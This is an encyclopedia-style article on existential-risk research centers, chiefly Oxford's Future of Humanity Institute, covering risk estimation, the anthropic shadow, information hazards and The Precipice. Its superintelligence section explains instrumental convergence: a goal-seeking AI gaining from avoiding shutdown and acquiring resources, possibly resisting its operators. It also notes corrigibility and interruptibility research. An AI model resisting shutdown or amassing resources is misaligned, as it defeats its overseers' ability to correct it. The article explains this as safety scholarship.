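# Existential-Risk Research Centers with Broad Mandates

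## What existential-risk research centers are

Existential-risk research centers study threats to humanity's survival or long-run prospects. Those with broad mandates study several threats together: nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, climate change, volcanic super-eruptions, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The main ones are the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) at Cambridge, and, outside universities, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

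The academic field around these centers is small. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for two international bodies, Sundaram and Mani (2025) searched the Scopus database of academic literature up to 2024. They found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", a count they call crude. The database misses much of the work, which appears in reports and on online forums, and some of the hits concern "existential risks" to a particular industry.

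### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what humanity could become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Sundaram and Mani cite thresholds ranging from the loss of 10% to 25% of the world's population. Existential risks are the extreme cases of global catastrophic risk.

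If a super-eruption darkened the sky for several years, harvests failed and a quarter of the world's people starved, the roughly two billion deaths would be a global catastrophe by any of these thresholds. It would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors still had farmland, libraries and working states, and rebuilt what they had lost within a century or two. Bostrom also classed a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as "endurable" rather than existential, but warned that the term does not mean acceptable.

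In practice the distinction is less clear, because nobody has seen a modern civilization recover from a loss on that scale. An analysis from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, raises the possibility that an extreme catastrophe would damage the culture and institutions on which scientific and social progress depends, leaving survivors exposed to further catastrophes for longer. So even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to study the eruption.

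An existential catastrophe also need not kill anyone. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), sorts the possibilities into four classes:

- Human extinction, before humanity reaches "technological maturity", meaning roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets that far.
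- Flawed realization: humanity gets there, in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and later destroys them for good.

The last three classes depend on a view of what humanity's potential is, and people disagree about that. Bostrom writes that permanently closing off the chance to transform human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe, but a reader who does not want humanity transformed will not count that as a loss. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion "not completely clear" and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. These definitions give different results for a world dictatorship that has a one-in-ten chance of ever falling, because humanity's potential barely survives while most of the future's expected value is lost.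 A 2015 definition from FLI, which Sundaram and Mani reproduce, does not rely on the idea of humanity's potential. It covers any risk that could eliminate humanity, or kill so many people that the survivors could not rebuild society to current standards of living.

### Why study events that have never happened

The usual justification is based on expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people now alive has an expected loss of eight million lives. A research program that lowered that probability by a hundredth, from 0.1% to 0.099%, would save 80,000 lives in expectation, a large benefit for the cost of a few dozen salaries.

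Bostrom goes much further by counting people who do not yet exist. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, people will live a total of 10^18 years, or about 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is worth 10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. He calls this the conservative figure because it leaves out space settlement and minds running on computers.

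He quotes a comparison based on the same idea, in which the philosopher Derek Parfit considers three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all later human history.

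Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most of all, in deciding what we do now. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The centers drew much of their staff and money from this movement.

Bostrom states that his sum assumes the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Many people reject at least one of these premises. In practice, nobody can measure a change of a millionth of a percentage point, or even be sure of its sign. Seth Baum (2026), GCRI's co-founder and director, lists on his website a 2015 paper in which he argued for starting from the concerns of the people who make decisions about catastrophic risks rather than from theoretical arguments about the future. The smaller calculation, which gives eight million,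 needs no premise about future people, but it does depend on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is hard to estimate without a precedent.

Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so the chance that one of them wipes us out in the next hundred is probably very low. Bostrom argues that we can't infer the same about engineered pathogens or machine intelligence, which our ancestors never faced. He compares our position to standing outside a cave without knowing whether a hungry lion is inside, where entering is unsafe even though the cave may be empty. He wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20% total existential risk this century were fairly typical among those who had looked into the matter, and that these estimates relied heavily on subjective judgment.

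A calculation that shows a disaster to be very unlikely may itself be wrong. Suppose a careful analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such analyses contains a serious mistake. If the true chance of disaster in the mistaken cases is as high as one in a thousand, the overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Most of the risk then comes from the possibility of error, so it makes sense to examine the quality of the analysis.

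Researchers have no record of past cases, so they work from substitutes. Sundaram and Mani name horizon-scanning (a systematic search for emerging threats), expert elicitation (structured questioning of specialists for their judgments) and building scenarios with several interested parties. Researchers also use near misses. A GCRI model of the probability of nuclear war draws on 60 historical incidents, including the Cuban missile crisis. These methods can show which assumptions an estimate depends on, and sometimes that two dangers share a cause, but they don't yield the kind of probability an insurer has for house fires.

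### Why study different risks in one place

Volcanologists, virologists and arms-control specialists already have their own departments and journals, so a center that combines their subjects has to show what it gains by doing so. The fullest answer comes from CSER's *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), which divides every catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a human failure to prevent or contain it. With a large asteroid, the food supply fails for lack of sunlight, dust spreads the damage through the atmosphere, and nobody has the means to deflect the asteroid.

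They then sorted eight scenarios in this way and found that asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear wars can all do their worst damage by blocking sunlight and causing harvests to fail. A method of producing food without sunlight would help in all three cases, but specialists in any one of these dangers will undervalue it. If each had one chance in a thousand of happening this century, a volcanologist considering only eruptions would put the chance of needing emergency food at one in a thousand, when it is about three in a thousand. Avin and colleagues add that usefulness against several risks does not by itself make a measure a priority, since cost, probability and effectiveness also matter.

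AI does not belong to that group, and its overlap with the other risks is less physical. Like engineered pathogens, it involves the spread of dangerous know-how, very little time to react, and institutions that governments have only begun to build. Some failures of prevention also occur with much older technologies. Avin and colleagues point to the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had the job of promoting it. A regulator of AI companies or virus laboratories could end up in the same position. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) lists traits that hazards of this size share. For example, they erode trust and cooperation, they bypass established response capacity, and responsibility for them is divided among governments. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt,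 Daniel and Sandberg (2020) describe three layers of defense that apply to every kind of extinction risk: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and ensuring that some people survive.

The other argument for breadth is that it lets a center compare risks. Money spent on asteroids is not available for pandemics, and an asteroid specialist has neither the data nor much incentive to say which matters more. Measures against different risks can also conflict. Nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid, but a program to keep them ready could make violent conflict more likely, a trade-off Baum analyzed in a 2019 publication. GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) states that work confined to one risk "can even be counterproductive" because it may lower that risk while raising another.

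One objection to broad mandates is that they sacrifice depth. It takes an agronomist to judge how crops would fare under a darkened sky, and someone who works with language models to judge whether one could deceive its operators. A team of ten that covers eight subjects will lack depth in most of them. Avin and colleagues accept that each critical system requires specialists, often from more than one discipline. Funders have had the same doubt. An early review by the charity evaluator GiveWell left open whether a philanthropist should back work on particular risks or work that cuts across them. In GCRI's experience, most funders preferred work on particular risks. Its 2024 report describes "a siloed environment more interested in targeted work", though Baum blames himself for the institute's small size. Funders' preferences are rather weak evidence that broad research is worse.

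The centers' best reply is that they can draw on the expertise of outside specialists. In 2024 GCRI reported a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists on whether COVID-19 came from wild animals or from research. GCRI didn't need a virologist on its staff to run the survey. This approach works for questions that specialists can answer in a questionnaire or a workshop, but much less well where the research consists of experiments, as a growing part of AI safety (research on making AI systems reliable, controllable and harmless) now does.

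### Three forms of organization

Most of the centers were set up as university institutes. The university, or one of its faculties, employs the staff, holds the money and approves the hiring. In return, the researchers get students, colleagues in other disciplines, and the standing of an old university when they write to a minister. At the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom tried to shield researchers from ordinary academic pressures, but FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which by FHI's account chose not to renew its staff's contracts. Cambridge's two centers are part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a third center for AI.

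The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is an independent think tank that describes its job as connecting scholarship with professional practice in government and industry. It has no host university that could close it or pay its rent. A charity called Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs acts as its fiscal sponsor, which makes donations to GCRI tax-deductible in the United States without GCRI having to be a registered charity itself.

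The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does research, but it also campaigns and makes grants. *Our mission* lists policy advocacy, public outreach, grantmaking, founding new organizations and convening events among FLI's activities. According to its *About us* page, FLI has more than twenty staff, who work mostly in policy, outreach and grantmaking teams. Such an organization can fund research that it could never do itself, and it can tell legislators what to do in terms that a university department would avoid. It also takes sides, so readers have more reason to check its claims against those of people who are not campaigning.

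| Center | Founded | Founders | Host | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | Faculty of Philosophy, University of Oxford | Closed 16 April 2024 |
| GCRI | 2011 | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | None (fiscal sponsor: Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs) | Active |
| CSER | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | University of Cambridge | Active |
| FLI | 2014 | Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Victoria Krakovna, Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark | None | Active |
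| LCFI | 2016 | University of Cambridge, with a Leverhulme Trust grant | University of Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley | Active |
| GPI | 2018 | Hilary Greaves (founding director) | University of Oxford | Closed end of July 2025 |

Sources differ on when CSER was founded. Sundaram and Mani, who work there, give 2011, but the *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* (2013) reports that the founders announced it in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding. The year given for LCFI comes from Wikipedia's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*.

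Two of the six fit the label "existential-risk center" only loosely. LCFI studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI, including effects that pose no existential risk. The Global Priorities Institute studied questions that matter to people trying to do the most good, including extinction, animal welfare and charitable giving. Smaller organizations elsewhere work on the same risks, including Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a think tank concerned with Latin American perspectives. Sundaram and Mani found no institution in Asia or Africa explicitly devoted to global catastrophic or existential risk.

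## The Future of Humanity Institute's research, 2005 to 2020

### A three-year project

FHI began in 2005 with enough money to pay a few salaries for three years. Bostrom was already in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when he heard that James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur, planned to fund research on the future there. He made his case to the university's development office. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small portion of it paid for FHI. Ough (2024) recounts this in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, drawing on interviews with Bostrom and former staff.

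Bostrom hired three researchers. One of them, Anders Sandberg, stayed until the institute closed and wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete, which matters because he is the source for much of what is known about FHI's inner workings.

FHI chose its research questions case by case, without a fixed list of subjects. In April 2006 Bostrom described its agenda as "opportunistic", meaning that staff would take up questions that they could analyze and whose answers would most improve humanity's ability to steer its future. Ten years later FHI's website listed three criteria: a question had to be critically important, other researchers had to be neglecting it, and someone at FHI had to have an idea of how to answer it. Once enough people elsewhere were working on a topic, FHI would try to move on.

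The staff later called much of this work macrostrategy, the study of how present actions connect to humanity's long-term outcomes. They looked especially for "crucial considerations", facts or arguments that would overturn a plan rather than adjust it. Sandberg compares finding one to noticing you have been holding the map upside down.

Bostrom offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them, so he could take a chance on unusual candidates. He didn't require the people he hired to teach. They had less freedom in the early years, when FHI depended on academic grants that came with obligations. FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, and Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this output may have done more to meet grant obligations than to advance FHI's mission.

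### From human enhancement to AI

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics of improving human abilities, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. FHI's share concerned cognitive enhancement, such as drugs that sharpen memory. As part of this work, Bostrom and Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, published the "reversal test" in 2006. If someone objects to raising average human intelligence, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. If that seems bad too, the objector should explain why the present level is the best one. Otherwise, the objection may only reflect attachment to the status quo.

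By about 2010 FHI was winding this work down. Sandberg says this was because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions and because enhancement looked likely to matter much less over the coming years than catastrophes or AI. FHI had held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, and Bostrom had co-edited a book of essays on the subject with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. AI was one of several topics, alongside asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology.

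In 2009 Bostrom started writing a book about existential risk. The chapter on AI kept growing until it displaced the rest, and he published it in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. FHI reorganized around AI while he wrote. It held its first conference on AI in January 2011, where participants received an early manuscript of the book and Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. It hired the technical AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey in 2011 and 2012.

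Bostrom came to FHI already interested in AI, having written a paper in 1997 predicting that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. The institute's focus on AI therefore didn't come solely from comparing all the risks and finding AI to be the largest, but its research seems to have changed how much of its time the institute thought AI deserved.

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. The Future of Humanity Institute's income rose sharply, and by the end of the 2010s the institute had around 40 staff, some of whom worked on subjects other than AI. Its publications from that decade include papers on refuges for surviving a catastrophe, rationing in healthcare, embryo selection, the absence of visible aliens and the insurance industry's reliance on shared computer models. The insurance work came from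 a partnership with the reinsurer Amlin, which Sandberg calls useful but "not a natural fit".

### How a flawed argument can outweigh a tiny risk

FHI's general work on risk started from a practical difficulty: for events that have never happened, an estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

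P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is sound. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion estimate, the first term is about 10^-9. The second term is the chance that the reasoning is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, or 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6, which is almost the whole total.

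Making the report's figure smaller hardly changes the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at FHI's 2008 conference, mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva. If 10^-40 replaces 10^-9 and the other numbers stay the same, the total is still one in a million.

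To gauge how often careful arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of biomedical papers and dosing errors in hospitals. A statistical model by other researchers estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals get. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases, despite knowing that lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues also distinguished between errors in a theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

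They then examined the case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. An influential analysis had put the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10^-9 per year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in the reasoning had one chance in ten thousand of containing an error, the whole had about a 0.3% chance of being unsound, more than a million times the figure it was meant to support. Safety arguments of this kind also relied on the fact that natural cosmic rays had bombarded the Earth, Moon and stars for billions of years without destroying them. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noted that observers will always find their own planet intact, however dangerous the universe, so the Earth's survival proves less than it seems to.

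Ord and colleagues used the formula to calculate how low the risk from the LHC would have to be. An accident would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, P(X|not A) × P(not A), the probability that the safety argument is flawed and a disaster occurs, must stay below about 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if the argument has only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume this without a further argument.

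Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to estimate that last quantity. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the gap, their new bound was less than 10^-12 per year, lower than the old one. A physicist could reasonably say that a mistake in a safety paper does little to make planet-destroying black holes more likely. Ord and colleagues accept something similar for dropping a pencil. No plausible mechanism links it to the end of the world, so the risk of dropping it cancels against the risk of not dropping it. The risk from a collider is harder to dismiss, but how much harder depends on physics and can't be worked out from the formula.

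The formula is more useful as a guide to reducing the risk of error. Independent arguments help because they would all have to fail for the conclusion to lose its support. Mangano and the physicist Steven Giddings had made a case of this kind for the LHC's safety in 2008. Several theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate immediately. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that became trapped in the Earth without destroying it. If they are both stable and neutral, any type that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

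Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still brings the total to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

### What 200,000 years of survival imply

Researchers can put an upper limit on the extinction risk from natural hazards despite the missing record. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked which overall extinction rates are compatible with humanity having survived until now, rather than estimating the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other hazards separately. This method also covers hazards that nobody has thought of yet.

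If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(-μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With μ = 6.9 × 10^-5, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting this long is about one in a million, so rates that high are almost impossible to reconcile with the fossils. A rate of about 1 in 87,000 a year would give humanity a one-in-ten chance of having survived, which is unlikely but not absurd. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers this second rate tenfold, to about 1 in 870,000 a year.

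Over a century, these three limits are about 0.7%, 0.11% and 0.01%. Each is based on how badly that rate fits the evidence compared with a very low rate. The fit alone doesn't give the probability that the true rate is below the limit, which also depends on how plausible each rate was beforehand. This distinction hardly matters when the fit is one in a million, but it does when the fit is one in ten.

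Other evidence is consistent with the limits. The highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 per million species per year, and species on the human branch of the family tree typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Volcanic eruptions of more than a thousand cubic kilometers probably don't threaten humanity's survival, even though they may occur every 17,000 years, which is nearly as often as the weakest limit allows for extinctions and about five times as often as the limit of 1 in 87,000 allows. People in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

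The result applies only to dangers our ancestors faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but their reasoning for this is much looser. They start from President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even, and assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone. That puts the risk for that year at no less than 1 in 3,000, more than four times the weakest limit on natural risk. If only one war in a million would kill everyone, the risk is 1 in 3 million, below even the strictest limit. They give no evidence for choosing one in a thousand over one in a million, so their claim about nuclear war rests on judgment, unlike their claim about natural risk, which they base on fossils.

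### The anthropic shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom's point about colliders also applies to the historical record in general. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people who estimate the frequency of catastrophes from past events will systematically underestimate the kinds that destroy observers.

If half of a thousand Earth-like planets suffer a great impact, and nine in ten impacts end all chance of intelligent life, observers will arise on the 500 untouched planets and on 50 of those hit. Only 9% of these 550 inhabited planets have an impact in their past, so astronomers who took that figure as the rate of impacts would underestimate the true rate of 50% by a factor of more than five. The catastrophes they can't see, because no observers arose after them, are said to lie in the "anthropic shadow".

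In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a Global Priorities Institute working paper, Thomas (2024) rejects the claim that the historical record is biased in this way. A simpler version of the objection had appeared two years earlier in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the user tobycrisford. The post describes an imaginary planet where the color of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Observers under a blue sky are unrepresentative, but once they have read the historical record, the color gives them no further information about the danger.

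Suppose, by the same reasoning, that the inhabitants of one of the thousand planets find no impact in their past and want to know whether impacts hit half of all planets or only one in a hundred. A clean record has a 50% chance under the first hypothesis and a 99% chance under the second, so it favors the second by about two to one. Someone worried about the shadow first excludes every dead planet. This raises the chances to 91% and 99.9%, so a clean record only slightly favors the second hypothesis. The critics reply that a planet with a clean record always has survivors, so the inhabitants' survival adds no information and there is no bias to correct.

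The remaining dispute is whether the inhabitants may treat their own existence as evidence, or must take it for granted because nobody could have observed the alternative. Philosophers have argued over this for decades in other settings, and Sandberg calls such reasoning "philosophically controversial". The critics seem right that the planet-counting argument does not prove a bias by itself, because it describes what an average survivor sees, which is a different question from what one survivor should infer from a particular record.

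Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether their bound on the natural extinction rate holds despite the anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because only surviving species can study their past, and found that it does. They assumed that a species like early humans develops science at a random time. If the extinction rate were very high, the few species that developed science would have done so early and would have short histories, but ours is long. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The test fails only if developing science takes an almost fixed time close to 200,000 years. They doubt this because some people in Africa made art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe.

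### Dangerous knowledge and the people who act on it

Bostrom and his colleagues also named several problems that many people had noticed but had no word for. One is the "information hazard", a term from Bostrom's 2011 paper for a risk that arises from true information. If a laboratory finds a simple way to make a virus resist existing vaccines, the finding helps both vaccine designers and anyone who wants to cause an epidemic. The term doesn't provide a solution, and keeping such findings secret also slows down defenders and prevents outsiders from checking the reasons for a decision.

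The unilateralist's curse explains why such decisions tend to go wrong in one direction. Suppose that ten laboratories have made the same discovery, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If one laboratory decides alone, the chance of publication is 10%. If all ten decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 - 0.9^10, or about 65%, even though all of them mean well and none is especially careless. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas proposed that people in this position should defer to the group or, better, set up institutions to decide together. The same calculation applies when every member of a group has a veto, so a good project will probably fail because someone misjudges it.

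In 2019, Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, that there may be some level of technology at which civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it achieves the right kind of global coordination. The physics of nuclear weapons happens to require rare materials and large factories. If people had been able to build one at home from glass, metal and a battery, it is hard to see how cities could have lasted. Any new invention might turn out to be that destructive and that easy to make.

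The hypothesis is hard to refute because it concerns technologies that don't exist yet, and the debate has mostly been about remedies. Stopping every individual from using a dangerous kitchen recipe would require far more surveillance than any free society has accepted, and a world government with such powers might become a permanent tyranny, which Bostrom elsewhere counts as an existential catastrophe. A milder remedy is differential technological development, which he proposed in 2002. It means speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones, for example by having broad vaccines ready before cheap machines for assembling viruses become available.

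### The argument about superintelligence

*Superintelligence* is about machines that far exceed human abilities, perhaps by improving their own design. Its argument that such machines could be dangerous relies on two claims that Bostrom published in 2012 and that Armstrong and others at FHI developed.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom's example, from 2003, is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Greater intelligence would make it better at producing paperclips but give it no reason to prefer anything else. The thesis is a reply to people who expect a sufficiently clever machine to work out what is right and then do it. It describes which combinations are possible and does not predict which goals engineers will produce.

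According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals lead to similar intermediate aims. A machine built to make paperclips will make more of them if nobody switches it off and if it has more metal, money and computing power. The same conditions would help a machine built to prove theorems or cure a disease. A system could therefore resist its operators without being hostile to them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had described these shared "drives" in 2008.

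Some FHI staff looked for designs that would avoid this. In a 2010 report, Armstrong proposed "utility indifference", which means setting a machine's goals so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing a particular event, such as its own shutdown. A 2015 paper written with researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California dealt with "corrigibility", the property of accepting correction. A 2016 paper examined how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

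The most substantial criticism came from inside the institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that most useful tasks do not need a single agent with its own goals. Companies could buy translation, design and research as separate services, each limited to its task, and get much of the benefit without building a system that would try to stay switched on. Both theses apply fully only to systems that pursue goals over long periods. Drexler's argument is stronger as a claim about what society needs to build than as a forecast, because customers may well pay for a system that plans and acts without supervision.

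FHI also studied the people who would build such systems. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race in which each team can skip safety work to move faster, and has a reason to do so when the winner takes everything. This work led toward AI governance, and FHI set up a separate program for it in 2017.

### Asking the experts

FHI's staff surveyed specialists at a time when few others did. The reports listed in the institute's *Archived Papers* include a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks and a 2011 survey on machine intelligence. The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom published a survey of AI experts in 2016, and Katja Grace and colleagues published a larger one in 2017.

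Sandberg says that the experts disagreed with each other, and that there is good reason to doubt both individual answers and averages as forecasts. The 2017 results show why, because the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years, but when they were asked about the automation of every job, which is nearly the same thing, they gave a 50% chance within 120 years. Researchers in later surveys by Grace and others predicted earlier dates, so these older answers are now mainly of historical interest. Their one lasting effect was to show that some people within the field, as well as philosophers, were concerned about extremely bad outcomes, including extinction.

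### The Precipice

In March 2020 Ord published *The Precipice*, which Sandberg calls the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience. Readers remember it mainly for a set of estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. These are some of them:

| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
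| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made risks that nobody foresees | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks | 1 in 6 |

The figure for natural disasters is the best supported, and it is close to the highest risk consistent with the survival of *Homo* since its beginning. The others are Ord's judgments after reading the research and talking to specialists. For AI, he began with the experts' view that there was roughly an even chance of machines surpassing humans at almost every task within the century. An overall risk of one in ten then implies about a one-in-five chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future if such machines arrive, though the one in five does not come from a model. Ord presents all the numbers as orders of magnitude and says that each could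 easily be three times too high or too low.

Critics have objected that such numbers look more exact than they are, and that the total depends almost entirely on its least certain parts. Without AI, engineered pandemics and the two groups of unspecified human-made risks, the total would be well under 1%. Other forecasters have given lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 1%. These figures are not directly comparable with Ord's, which also counts collapses and tyrannies that leave survivors. Nobody has a record of predicting events of this kind, so there is little reason to trust either group over the other.

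Thorstad (2023) makes a different criticism, which applies even if high estimates of the risk are correct. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he argues that calculations of the value of reducing such risks often confuse the risk in one period with the total over all time, ignore the risks that remain afterward, and neglect how populations actually change. Ord's estimate illustrates the second mistake. If the chance of catastrophe were one in six in every century, humanity could expect to complete about five more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would raise that to six. The extra century would be valuable, but far less so than the millions of centuries that make the cause look overwhelmingly important.

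Ord's answer, which gives the book its title, is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will fall steeply if we survive it. Parfit had the same hope, writing in 2011 that if we act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" (quoted in MacAskill, 2020, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*). The hope may be justified, for instance if people settle on other planets or learn to control dangerous technologies. But the enormous value that longtermists attach to reducing risk today depends on the risk falling later, and there is much less evidence that it will fall than that risks exist now.

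### Which ideas lasted

FHI's clearest success was getting other people to study its subjects. A 2025 academic review, *Extinction of the human species*, cites Bostrom and Ord alongside the astronomer Martin Rees for the concern that humanity faces imminent threats of extinction. FHI's influence on AI came partly through its researchers. Jan Leike, who worked at FHI in the mid-2010s, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. According to Ough, Owain Evans and two junior colleagues at FHI helped create a widely used test of whether language models tell the truth. It is hard to say how much credit belongs to the institute, since researchers this able might have done similar work elsewhere.

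Bostrom published the concept of existential risk in 2002 and that of astronomical waste in 2003, before FHI existed, though Sandberg lists both among basic concepts "originally invented at FHI". Astronomical waste is the argument that delay in settling space prevents enormous numbers of possible lives. Drexler had practiced exploratory engineering, the analysis of machines that physics allows but nobody can yet build, long before he joined FHI in 2011. In 1983, Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut had used cosmic rays to judge the safety of particle accelerators. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines designing better machines, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on the dangers of superintelligence independently of Oxford.

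Sandberg acknowledges elsewhere in his history that FHI was often not the only early actor, and that outside associates did "the lion's share" of building some of the fields. His description of the institute as a stable home for people working on subjects that had no department fits the record better than his list of inventions.

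## The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and other small independent organizations, from 2011

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011. It never had more than five staff, while FHI grew to around 40 at Oxford. By GCRI's account, Baum and Barrett had met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the leading professional society for people who study risks of all kinds. They relied more on the methods engineers use to judge the safety of power stations and chemical plants, whereas most of FHI's early ideas came from philosophy.

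### A think tank without an office

GCRI has no central office. *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, a listing on the nonprofit jobs website Idealist, describes people based around the world who coordinate by phone and internet. This keeps costs low. According to *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 Updates*, GCRI produced six research papers and ran a separate outreach initiative in 2018 with about one and a half full-time workers and a budget of around $140,000. That is at most about $23,000 per paper, because the budget also covered the outreach.

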